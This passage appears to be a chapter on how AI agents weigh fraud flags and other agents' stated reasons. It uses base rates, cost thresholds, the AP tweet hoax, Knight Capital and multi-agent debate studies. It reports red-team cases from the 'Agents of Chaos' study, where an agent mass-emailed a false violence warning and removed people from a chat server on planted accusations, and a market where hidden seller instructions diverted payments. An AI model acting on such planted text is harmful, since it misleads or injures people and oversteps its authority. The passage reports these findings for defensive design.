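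Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but object that this replaces reputation with economic regulation. That is hardly a drawback for a buyer, because such a bond gives the supplier a reason to keep its promise on this order, whatever its history and whichever model it runs. Friedman and Resnick point out that a bond, unlike an entry fee, needs somebody to decide who is right in a dispute.

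A bond also ties up money. If an arbitrator would uphold a valid complaint 90% of the time, the pump supplier's bond would have to exceed $90,000 to outweigh the $81,000 it could gain by cheating. A small supplier might not have that much to spare. The purchasing agent could instead take the pumps in ten batches of 50 and pay for each batch separately. The supplier would then gain only $8,100 by cheating on a batch, so a bond of slightly more than $9,000 would be enough.

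## Acting on a warning flag

Smaller batches and a bond would limit what the purchasing agent could lose to the pump supplier, but the agent still has to decide what to do about the payment company's fraud flag. A flag gives less detail than a price or a score because it has only two values. It is also usually urgent, since a warning about a payment is little use once the money has gone. Ignoring a correct flag may do more harm than acting on a false one, because the buyer could lose the whole payment rather than just a day.

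The screening agent has already weighed those costs. It probably estimated how likely fraud was and raised the flag because the estimate passed a threshold it had chosen for its own purposes. The purchasing agent may need a different threshold.

### How likely a flagged supplier is to be a fraud

The first example of a fraud flag assumed that one in five suppliers was fraudulent. Suppose instead that fraud is rare and the screening agent is much more accurate. Only 0.5% of suppliers are fraudulent, and the agent flags 95% of those and 2% of honest suppliers. Among 100,000 suppliers, the numbers are:

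| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Honest | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,465 | 97,535 | 100,000 |

The probability that a flagged supplier is fraudulent is 475/2,465, or about 19%. About four out of five flags are false because honest suppliers outnumber fraudulent ones by 199 to 1.

People often overlook this base rate, the share of all cases that are fraudulent. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and gives a false positive for 10% of healthy women. Because 1% of the women have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Even physicians sometimes put that figure at 80%, the detection rate.

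The same flag can mean very different things in different markets:

| Share of suppliers that are fraudulent | Probability of fraud after a flag |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 19% |
| 2% | 49% |
| 5% | 71% |
| 20% | 92% |

A screening agent that reports a probability instead of a flag may have calculated it for a different market. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a formula for correcting this, which is simplest in odds:

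corrected odds = reported odds × (base-rate odds here / base-rate odds there)

If the screening agent reports a 71% probability of fraud for a marketplace where 5% of suppliers are fraudulent, its reported odds are 2.5 and the base-rate odds are 1/19. Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by the purchasing agent's own base-rate odds of 1/199 gives corrected odds of about 0.24, or 19% again. The correction assumes that fraudulent suppliers look much the same in both markets, and that honest ones do too.

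### When the probability is high enough

Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is to act than to do nothing if the supplier is honest. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to do nothing than to act if the supplier is fraudulent. If p is the probability of fraud, acting is better on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F/(F + M)

Suppose the purchasing agent owes the supplier a routine payment of $1,000. Holding it back costs $10 if the supplier is honest and saves the $1,000 if it is fraudulent. The agent could also drop the supplier. Replacing an honest supplier would cost $5,000, and keeping a fraudulent one would cost $3,000.

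| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Average result at 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the payment | $10 | $1,000 | 1% | Gains $185 |
| Drop the supplier | $5,000 | $3,000 | 62.5% | Loses about $3,460 |

The flag alone justifies holding the payment, even though it is probably false. Finding out why the screening agent raised it could save at most $10. Without the flag, the probability of fraud would be 0.5% or less, and holding the payment would cost more than it saved.

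To justify dropping the supplier, the purchasing agent would need further evidence that is at least seven times as likely to come from a fraudulent supplier as from an honest one. A second flag with the same error rates would be more than enough if it was independent of the first, since it would raise the probability of fraud to 92%.

Elkan applies the same reasoning to card payments. In the example, refusing a payment costs the card company $20 if the payment is legitimate and gains it $20 if the payment is fraudulent. Approving a payment earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. If a payment has a 19% chance of being fraudulent, the company should approve it below about $70 and refuse it above that, although most of the payments it refuses will be legitimate.

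### Starting with a step that can be undone

The purchasing agent needs little evidence to hold a payment, largely because it can release the payment tomorrow. Winning back a supplier it has dropped is harder. An agent can therefore often take a small, reversible step in response to a flag that comes without reasons, and put off the decision that is hard to reverse until it knows more.

If a purchasing agent holds a flagged payment for a day, the delay is useful only if somebody learns something in that time. Otherwise the agent makes the same payment a day late.

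A slightly more detailed signal can also help. Suppose the screening agent gave a red flag to 300 of the fraudulent suppliers and 100 of the honest ones, and an amber flag to the rest of the suppliers it flags, of which 175 are fraudulent and 1,890 are honest. A supplier with a red flag would have a 75% chance of being fraudulent, which is enough to drop it. With an amber flag the chance would be 8%, which justifies only a hold. The purchasing agent could then choose the right response to each flag without seeing any of the evidence.

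### A false report from a trusted account

On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, to report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Barack Obama. According to Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013), the S&P 500 share index fell 0.93% in three minutes, briefly wiping $136.5 billion off the value of its companies. The AP soon said the report was false. Its own account, published in Dawn as *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*, says the Dow Jones index had recovered all its losses ten minutes after the tweet.

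Trading programs took part in the selling, but they may not have started it. Eric Hunsader, who ran a market research firm, told Fortune (2013) that the first high-speed traders reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, although most such programs respond within milliseconds. He thought people had sold first and programs had followed the falling price. Manoj Narang, the head of an electronic trading firm, gave a similar explanation in CBS News' *How a fake tweet sent the Dow plunging*. Other experts told the AP that programs might have sold in response to the tweet itself, since some could read Twitter and the words "explosions", "Obama" and "White House" are alarming together.

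Selling may have been reasonable. Suppose a fund owned $1 million of shares and expected them to fall by 5% if the report was true. By not selling, it risked losing $50,000. If it sold after a 1% fall and the report was false, it would lose about $10,000 by buying the shares back at the old price. Selling would therefore be worthwhile if the chance that the report was true was above 10,000/60,000, or about 17%. A trader who knew how rarely the AP makes such mistakes might have put the chance higher than that. For a program that searched for keywords from any source, a match would have been a much weaker reason to sell. Narang estimated that such searches would produce at least 99 false alarms for every real event.

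A step that one agent can undo cheaply can be expensive to undo when thousands of agents respond to the same flag. One fund can easily reverse a sale of shares if it sells alone, but when many traders sell at once, the last to sell get the lowest price and have to pay more than that to buy back.

The AP had every reason to be accurate, but it hadn't sent the message. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that the attack followed attempts to steal passwords from the AP's network. A second news agency's report would have been a useful check, and one analyst told the AP that professional investors would normally look for one. The message was retweeted 4,000 times in under five minutes (University at Buffalo, 2015), but the retweets didn't confirm it because they only repeated it. Similarly, before taking a drastic step, the purchasing agent could contact the payment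 company through a separate channel to confirm that the company sent the flag.

### Ninety-seven unread emails

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, made the opposite mistake on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings, the firm had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which no longer stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough.

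From about 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the faulty server turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Under the threshold rule, somebody should have investigated the emails. Suppose an hour of an engineer's time cost $200 and a serious fault in the trading system could cost $10 million. An hour's check would have been worthwhile if there was more than a 1 in 50,000 chance that the emails pointed to such a fault. A few emails would have been enough to justify the check, and all 97 were no stronger evidence because one fault caused them all.

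The emails included part of the reason for the warning, the name of the function involved, but this didn't help because nobody was responsible for reading them. The SEC found that including the messages in Knight's system monitoring could have prevented the loss. An automatic limit would also have helped. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders.

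After trading began, the staff tried to repair the fault while the system was running. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. A repair required a correct diagnosis, whereas disconnecting the system from the market would have stopped the losses from growing whatever the cause. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect.

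### When cheap responses become expensive

If buyers hold one $1,000 payment to each of the 2,465 flagged suppliers, the false alarms cost them $19,900 and the correct flags save them $475,000. But this ignores the cost to honest suppliers. If a hold costs an honest supplier $300, perhaps because it has to borrow to pay wages, a false alarm costs the buyer and supplier $310 in total. The threshold then rises to 24%, so a flag alone no longer justifies a hold.

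The harm also grows with the number of buyers. If 300 of them hold back $1,000 each, the supplier is $300,000 short, which could set off the feedback loop of late deliveries and new flags. One precaution is to let each hold expire after a day or two unless somebody finds further evidence.

A low threshold also gives rivals a reason to get honest suppliers falsely flagged. A flag can cut off a supplier's income for a while, even if no buyer believes the supplier is probably a fraud. Holding flagged payments would remain worthwhile for buyers until flagged honest suppliers outnumbered flagged fraudulent ones by 100 to 1. In this market, that would take 47,500 flagged honest suppliers, nearly half of the total.

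Fining the sender for every false flag would discourage attackers, but it would also punish a careful screening agent whose flags are false four-fifths of the time. A fairer approach would be to compare each sender's rate of false flags with the rate it claims, and to investigate senders whose flags concentrate on a competitor.

Honest senders may also raise too many flags if they face penalties only for missing fraud. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) analyses this problem in money laundering enforcement, where banks must report suspicious transactions. When the fines for failing to report are too high, banks also report transactions that they find less suspicious, so a larger number of reports can contain less information.

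Suppose the screening agent responds to such fines by flagging 99% of fraudulent suppliers and 20% of honest ones. It catches 20 more frauds and flags 17,910 more honest suppliers. The probability of fraud after a flag drops to 2.4%, which still justifies a hold. But the extra holds cost buyers $179,100 and save them only $20,000. If the buyers then ignored half the flags because of the false alarms, they would stop about 248 frauds, down from 475 originally.

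Pressure to report doesn't always have this effect. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, studied inspections of Italian banks. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Inspectors can check how well a bank monitors transactions, which may encourage better reporting than fining the bank for each suspicious transaction it misses.

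### Whether AI agents weigh the two errors correctly

A purchasing agent built on a language model may not apply the threshold rule unless its operator tells it what each error costs. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* by giving models descriptions of patients. They asked for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, whether to send the patient to hospital. From the two sets of answers, they worked out how many times worse each model treated a missed emergency than an unnecessary visit. This ratio varied widely between models when the prompt didn't say how serious each error was.

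The researchers then stated the ratio in plain language. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed it closely across most of the range. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, and some smaller models without reasoning hardly changed. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reported worse results in four older models, with only two of 12 combinations of model and wording responding correctly to the size of both costs.

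To avoid relying on this ability, operators can ask the model only for a probability and apply the threshold in ordinary software. Most of the models that Yamin and colleagues tested ranked patients well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so operators should choose the threshold by checking which value works best on past cases.

Agents that investigate flags can make the opposite mistake of dismissing them too easily. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave agents 1,247 computer security alerts, 225 of which came from real attacks. The agents could search the surrounding records before closing an alert or passing it to a human analyst. The researchers tried five common ways of organising the work, all using GPT-4.1, and even with the best one, the agents dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

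The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. One of the five designs dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when they found some. An empty search is good evidence against an attack only if the search would probably have turned up records of a real one.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that required stronger evidence to close an alert. One agent proposed a decision, another challenged it, and a third could order more searches before deciding. The system dismissed only 3.1% of attack alerts. It passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other designs, but nearly all the alerts it passed on were real attacks. The challenge and the extra searches may have contributed to the improvement, along with the stricter standard.

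Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in this test and would usually be much rarer in practice. The system wrongly passed about 1.2% of harmless alerts to analysts. If only one alert in 1,000 came from an attack and the error rates stayed the same, about 92% of the alerts it passed on would be false alarms.

### Warnings between AI agents

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents their own email accounts, lasting memory and access to a shared chat server, and invited twenty researchers to try to mislead them. The study describes individual cases, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

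In one case, a researcher pretended to be the owner of an agent called Ash, said that a named person was planning violence, and told Ash to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed its entire contact list and tried to post the warning on a social network for AI agents, but only an unrelated suspension stopped the post. A mass warning is hard to undo, so Ash needed much stronger evidence to send one than to ask its owner privately.

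Correcting such a message may not stop it from spreading. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) reports experiments in which honest agents sometimes kept repeating false evidence after the agent that introduced it was gone.

Ash also acted on planted accusations. A researcher persuaded it to adopt rules in a document the researcher could edit, then added a list of banned members with invented reasons such as violence or privacy violations. When asked to enforce the list, Ash removed people from the chat server, including other researchers, without verifying the reasons given.

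Other agents were more careful. One refused to publish a fake system update after decoding a hidden section and finding instructions that would have made other agents send out their identifiers and spread a false warning about data loss.

Two agents, Doug and Mira, received an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They rejected the warning, which was false, but their main check was to ask the owner's chat account whether it was genuine. They got a yes, but an impostor would also have said yes, so the answer was almost no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio was close to 1). A phone call to the owner would have been a better test.

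Doug and Mira handled a warning better. A researcher asked each of them to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. After reading Mira's summary of its work, Doug warned that the researcher had approached both of them the same way, with a friendly conversation about research, then a request to list files, then a request to move one. Mira could check this against its own messages, and it agreed to refuse such requests in future. But Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new rule in Mira's saved memory, so Mira might not have followed it the next time.

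## What another agent's reasons are worth

Doug's warning helped Mira because it came with reasons that Mira could compare with its own messages. Premise 5 is that getting and checking the reasons would take more effort than it is worth. Whether that is true depends partly on whether the other agent sends evidence the receiver didn't have or only a fluent argument for the answer it has already given.

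### Five agents with the same information

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured what arguments add when nobody has any extra evidence. Five agents, all using GPT-4o, independently answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They disagreed on about a fifth of the questions. On 1,040 of these, each agent answered again in three separate trials, always starting from its first answer:

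- In one, it reconsidered without seeing anyone else's answer.
- In another, it saw the other four agents' answers.
- In the last, it saw their answers and their reasoning.

This gave 5,200 cases, one for each pairing of an agent with a question. In 37% of them, the agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. Anyone who counted changes after a discussion would have credited many of these to the other agents.

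In the remaining 3,277 cases, the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. It then adopted another agent's answer, shown without reasoning, in 29.3% of them. In another 487 cases, it kept its answer after seeing only the other agents' answers, and switched to one of them only after reading the reasoning.

| What it took to change the answer | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
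|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing bare answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Reading the reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The changes that only reasoning produced were wrong slightly more often than right, though the gap is small enough to be chance. These were also the hardest cases, since agents that were easy to correct had already switched. Over all the disputed questions, reasoning made individual agents a little more accurate but did not improve the accuracy of the group's majority vote. The last column counts tokens, the pieces of words by which providers measure and charge for model use.

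| | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority accuracy, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| After reconsidering alone | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| After seeing bare answers | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| After reading the reasoning | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Sharing the reasoning used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone, but the majority was right equally often. Sharing led the majority to the right answer on 107 questions it would otherwise have missed, and to a wrong answer on 107 others.

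Hao and colleagues also compared agents that had similar numbers of peers agreeing with them. Wrong agents with at least one correct peer adopted the right answer 33% of the time after seeing bare answers and 40% after reading the reasoning. But agents that started out right also switched to a wrong answer more often after reading the reasoning, 32% of the time compared with 24%. Reasoning made the agents easier to persuade but not noticeably better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

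Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had similar results in *The Cost of Consensus* with teams of ten small models. Exchanging reasoning used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as letting each agent correct itself, and accuracy was no higher. This may be partly because often no agent has the right answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Debate Helps* that discussion can beat voting when some agent proposes the right answer and the evidence lets the others recognise it. In about half of the cases where one of the GPT-4o agents was wrong and stuck to its answer alone, none of the other four was right either.

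Newer models may not change their answers when they hear other agents' reasons. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models from the GPT-5.6 family and others debate 50 questions about political and social opinions. The models ended with the option they had started with in at least 92% of comparisons. How much they said they agreed with one another depended heavily on whether Qian had told them to be friendly or hostile, so an agent that says it finds a reason convincing may not have changed its mind. These questions have no correct answers, though, so the models may have been right to keep their original choices.

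Agents seem to get more from narrower exchanges. In *Beyond Answer Sharing*, Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) made each agent respond to another's current reasoning, for example by rebutting or refining it. Majority accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher than in an ordinary debate. In *Where Reasoning Diverges*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) limited the debate to the earliest step on which agents disagreed. Their method was the most accurate on average for all ten models they tried, by up to 7.2 points over the best conventional method. An agent that disagrees with another would therefore do better to ask about the first step they disagree on than to request a full explanation.

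### When the other agent knows something different

All five GPT-4o agents saw the same question and nothing else, so their reasons could contain arguments but no new facts. The screening agent's reasons could contain facts that are new to the purchasing agent, because it has records the purchasing agent has never seen.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, compared tasks where agents had different evidence. In one, three agents each had an independent sensor reading about a machine. A simple formula combined their probabilities into exactly the right estimate, so they didn't need to share anything else. In another, one agent knew what a customer had ordered, a second knew a product's specifications, and the question was whether the two matched. This resembles the problem of the two coins. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in only 44 of 60 cases,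 while a model that received the specifications themselves got all 60 right.

Chu and Shen also tested whether it helps to ask a specific question first. One agent had an error code and another had a manual with 16 or 64 entries, but they could exchange only 64 tokens. When the second agent didn't know the code and had to send as many entries as would fit, the answer was right in 74 of 100 cases, compared with every case when it learned the code first. Asking first made no difference when the agent could compress the whole manual into one message.

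An agent can receive all the evidence and still miss the relevant part. With a larger limit, the receiver got a complete compressed manual of 1,024 entries but found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. It succeeded in all 25 when the researchers gave it more room to reason. These were small models, and larger ones might not have needed the extra room.

The largest gains from sharing evidence come from HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decision tasks in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025). In each task, the facts every agent knows favour a wrong option, and each agent also has facts of its own. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. One knows that the river level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The agents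 need both facts to rule out the bridge.

Across 15 models, a single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while groups that had to share them through discussion managed only 30.1%. Li and colleagues then changed how the agents communicated in 18 of the tasks:

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and a reason to doubt the leading option | 80.0% | 72.7% |
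| Each agent discloses everything it knows at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

These gains are far larger than any that came from reasoning among agents with the same information. Qian describes a similar pattern in a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. Debates between AI systems helped a judge when the debaters had read an article that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when the debaters had no such advantage.

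### Why useful evidence goes unsaid

The GPT-4.1 agents could use the facts once they had them, but rarely brought them up. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines one cause of this in nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the main task, five agents chose between two job candidates. A shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate, while the agents' combined private findings favoured the stronger. In each round, every agent published a recommendation and could disclose one finding. The researchers also asked each agent privately for its answer.

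Their model of the discussion uses three rates:

- c is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority publicly states the majority's answer instead of its own.
- a is how often an agent that does this also adopts the majority's answer in private.
- γ is how much more often agents who see dissent move to the right answer than away from it.

Imagine a team in which nearly everyone is wrong. In each round, it loses a share c × a of its few correct agents, because they go along with the majority and come to share its view. The correct agents who speak up win over others, which adds a share (1 − c) × γ. The correct minority grows only if the second number is larger, which means that c must be below a critical rate:

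c* = γ/(γ + a)

With γ at 0.6 and a at 0.5, the team can recover as long as agents hide their disagreement less than 55% of the time. If a rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 40%.

As the theory predicts, discussion beat voting by a smaller margin when teams' withholding rates were higher relative to their critical rates. The same was true on HiddenBench and a set of medical cases, but results on a third benchmark were unclear. Telling agents to state their honest answer even if everyone else disagreed increased the benefit of discussion, while forcing them always to hide their disagreement nearly eliminated that benefit.

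Models that reasoned before answering hid their disagreement less often, but they privately adopted the majority's answer more readily. They also shared mostly findings that supported their own recommendation. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, shared the decisive evidence more often and gained more from discussion. Switching reasoning off also increased the gain from discussion. The agents in this experiment couldn't argue freely, so the results mainly concern which facts they chose to share.

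A selection of true facts can mislead as badly as a false one. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier with a spotless electrical safety record that took nine days to respond to urgent repair requests. A purchasing agent that hears only about the safety record may well choose the wrong supplier. Asking the sender "Why do you recommend this supplier?" invites that same fact, so the agent should also ask what evidence the sender found against the supplier.

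Copying can distort reasons as well as verdicts. The models in this study gave extra weight to facts labelled as known to several agents, even though the researchers had simply given those facts to more agents. In tasks where the widely known facts were misleading, removing the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points.

### When the stated reason isn't the real one

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns against trusting a model because its written reasoning looks faithful. Studies from the second half of 2026, including *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) and *Would this change your answer?* (2026), found that models' explanations or visible reasoning sometimes leave out things that affect what the models do.

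An agent's stated reason can be useful even if it isn't the real one, as long as the receiver can check it. Suppose the screening agent flagged the pump supplier because its name resembled that of a known fraudster, but says it did so because the supplier's bank account appeared in an earlier fraud case. If the purchasing agent looks up the case and finds the account there, it has good evidence of fraud, regardless of how the screening agent arrived at the flag.

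Faithfulness does matter when the purchasing agent combines the reason with the flag. If the bank account led to the flag, the purchasing agent should count the two as one piece of evidence. If something else led to it, the flag may deserve some weight of its own. Faithfulness matters even more to anyone who wants to predict how the screening agent will treat the next supplier.

Some explanations are simple to test. A model that rejects a candidate usually names something the candidate lacks. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes experiments that add the missing fact and check whether the model changes its choice. The payment company could run a similar test by resubmitting the supplier's details with a different bank account. If the flag stayed, the account probably wasn't the only reason for it.

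### A sender that wants a larger order

The screening agent might give an unfaithful reason without gaining anything by it, but a supplier's agent has a motive to mislead. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a receiver can learn from a sender whose interests differ slightly from the receiver's, when the message costs nothing to send and the receiver can't check it.

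Suppose the number of pumps the buyer needs depends on how often they fail, which only the supplier's agent knows. The right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 500. The buyer wants to order that number, while the supplier's agent wants it to order 50 more, which is a bias of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each one's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual order and the order it prefers.

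The supplier's agent can't credibly report the exact number. If the buyer believed it, the agent would add 50. If the buyer subtracted 50 to correct for this, the agent would add 100, and so on.

But the supplier's agent can credibly say "low" or "high". If "low" means fewer than 150 pumps and "high" means more, the buyer orders the middle of the range, which is 75 pumps for "low" and 325 for "high". When the right number is exactly 150, the supplier's agent would like an order of 200, which is 125 away from both possible orders. It prefers the order of 75 when the right number is below 150 and the order of 325 when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

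Adding "medium" would break this. For the supplier's agent to be indifferent at each boundary, every range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 200 pumps. Three ranges would need more than 0 + 200 + 400 = 600 pumps, but there are only 500. In general, the sender can use N different messages credibly only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

where b is the bias on the 0-to-1 scale. A bias of 0.01 allows seven messages, 0.1 allows two, and 0.25 or more allows only one, which tells the receiver nothing.

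The limit applies to messages of any length. The supplier's agent could write ten pages about bearings and operating temperatures, but if the buyer can't check any of it, the document conveys no more than "low" or "high". That still reduces the buyer's typical error from 144 pumps to 88. A real language model might be more honest than the theory assumes, but the buyer can't see the instructions its operator writes for it.

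### Evidence a sender can hide but not fake

Buyers can learn much more if they ask for something they can verify. Paul Milgrom analysed this case in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose an independent laboratory has graded the supplier's pumps from 1 to 5, with every grade equally likely. The supplier can show the certificate or hide it, but can't forge it. Buyers pay more for a higher expected grade.

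1. If buyers assumed that a supplier without a certificate had average pumps, with a grade of 3, suppliers with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs.
2. Buyers would realise that only grades 1 to 3 stay hidden, with an average of 2. Suppliers with a 3 would then show their certificates too.
3. The hidden grades would now be 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so suppliers with a 2 would do the same.
4. Only suppliers with a 1 would have nothing to gain, and buyers would know exactly what their silence meant.

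The supplier is as biased as before, but a buyer that treats silence as bad news learns every grade.

The argument works only if the buyer knows that the certificate exists. If half of all suppliers had never had their pumps tested, suppliers without a certificate would have an average grade of about 2.6, and those with a 1 or a 2 could pass as untested. Silence is also weaker evidence of a bad grade if disclosure is expensive or would expose other customers' data.

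A purchasing agent should therefore find out what evidence a sender has before asking for it. An agent that knows there are five inspection reports from this year can request all five and notice if one is missing, whereas a general question about quality lets the sender choose what to include. The same approach works with senders that have no motive to mislead, such as the models that shared mainly findings that favoured their own choice.

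### Text that persuades or gives orders

Reasons can also do harm that a bare number can't. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues gave a model a question, an answer marked as its own earlier one, which was correct, and a wrong answer from another agent. They varied only how the other agent presented the wrong answer:

| Presentation of the wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it | Qwen3-Plus adopted it |
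|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With a claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With general text that solved nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o tended to give in, so the percentages would be lower in an ordinary discussion. But plausible reasoning misled all three models more often than an answer alone did.

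People have the same weakness. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI assistant argued for false answers to scientific reasoning questions. Even after people had received feedback showing that it had been wrong four times in a row, it persuaded them 61% of the time.

Text can also contain instructions. A language model may confuse other agents' messages with its operator's orders because it receives both in the same form. In Microsoft's simulated market, sellers diverted weaker models' payments by hiding instructions in the sellers' descriptions. A risk score from 0 to 100 may be false, but it can't contain an instruction to pay a different account. When the purchasing agent can spend money and the sender is a stranger, a number alone may be safer than an explanation.

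The usual defence is to separate the agent that reads the text from the one that acts. One model, with no access to payments, reads the explanation and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as a bank account and a case number. Ordinary software looks up the case, and the purchasing agent receives only whether the account appears in it. A hidden instruction could still corrupt the form, but a made-up case number would fail the lookup. However, the form has no field for a reason its designers did not expect.

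### Reasons the receiver can check

In each of these cases, a reason is most useful when the receiver can verify it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that, as a general rule, an explanation of AI advice helps people only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer.

Two later studies fit the rule. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI system that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the system's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%. The explanations helped people accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones. An LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to check an argument about it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations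 of an AI system's predictions made people rely more on the predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate on average.

The reasons an agent might receive differ a lot in this respect:

| Kind of reason | What the receiver can check | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | Whether the argument is consistent and fits what it already knows | The facts in the narrative, and that it omits nothing important |
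| List of sources | Whether the sources exist, and whether it has already counted them | The sender's reading of the sources |
| Raw evidence | What each item shows | That the items are genuine and complete |
| Machine-checkable proof | Every step | That the proof's assumptions are true and its conclusion is the one that matters |

A narrative is the easiest kind of explanation to get from a language model, but it is also the hardest to check. A list of sources is short and often a better first request, but the agent has to look them up because a model can invent sources.

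Raw evidence is better still when the agent has the time and skill to interpret it. A digital signature can show that a bank issued a document and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't show that the sender included every document.

### Relying on a proof without understanding it

Proofs are the extreme case, because a receiver can be sure of the conclusion without following the argument. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, regardless of who wrote the proof or why. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs for three problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems have since produced Lean-checked proofs of research results.

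A mathematician can use such a result without trusting the model, understanding its strategy or knowing whether its explanation is faithful. Running the checker is usually much easier than finding the proof. The receiver still examines the reasons, but with a program instead of its own judgment, so this isn't quite deferring. The checker doesn't help a mathematician who also wants to understand the proof in order to learn from it or adapt it to another problem.

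The receiver should still run the check itself and have Lean list everything the proof assumes. Lean gives only a warning when an author writes "sorry" in place of a missing step, and authors can also add their own axioms.

An agent relying on a proof also has to read the statement that the proof establishes. Suppose a payment agent's developer offers a Lean proof that the agent can never overdraw an account. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If the proof represents the balance as a natural number, the balance can't fall below zero whatever the agent spends. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't show that the agent can't overdraw a real account. Reading the definitions takes some expertise, but they are usually much shorter than the proof.

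Few of the purchasing agent's questions can be settled by a proof. For example, no proof can show that a supplier will deliver. But some answers are as easy to check as a proof. If a shipping agent says that 500 pumps will fit into three trucks, the purchasing agent can ask for the loading plan, add up the weights and measure the spaces. It does not need to know how the shipping agent found the plan or whether that agent had a motive to mislead it.

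## Deciding whether to ask for reasons

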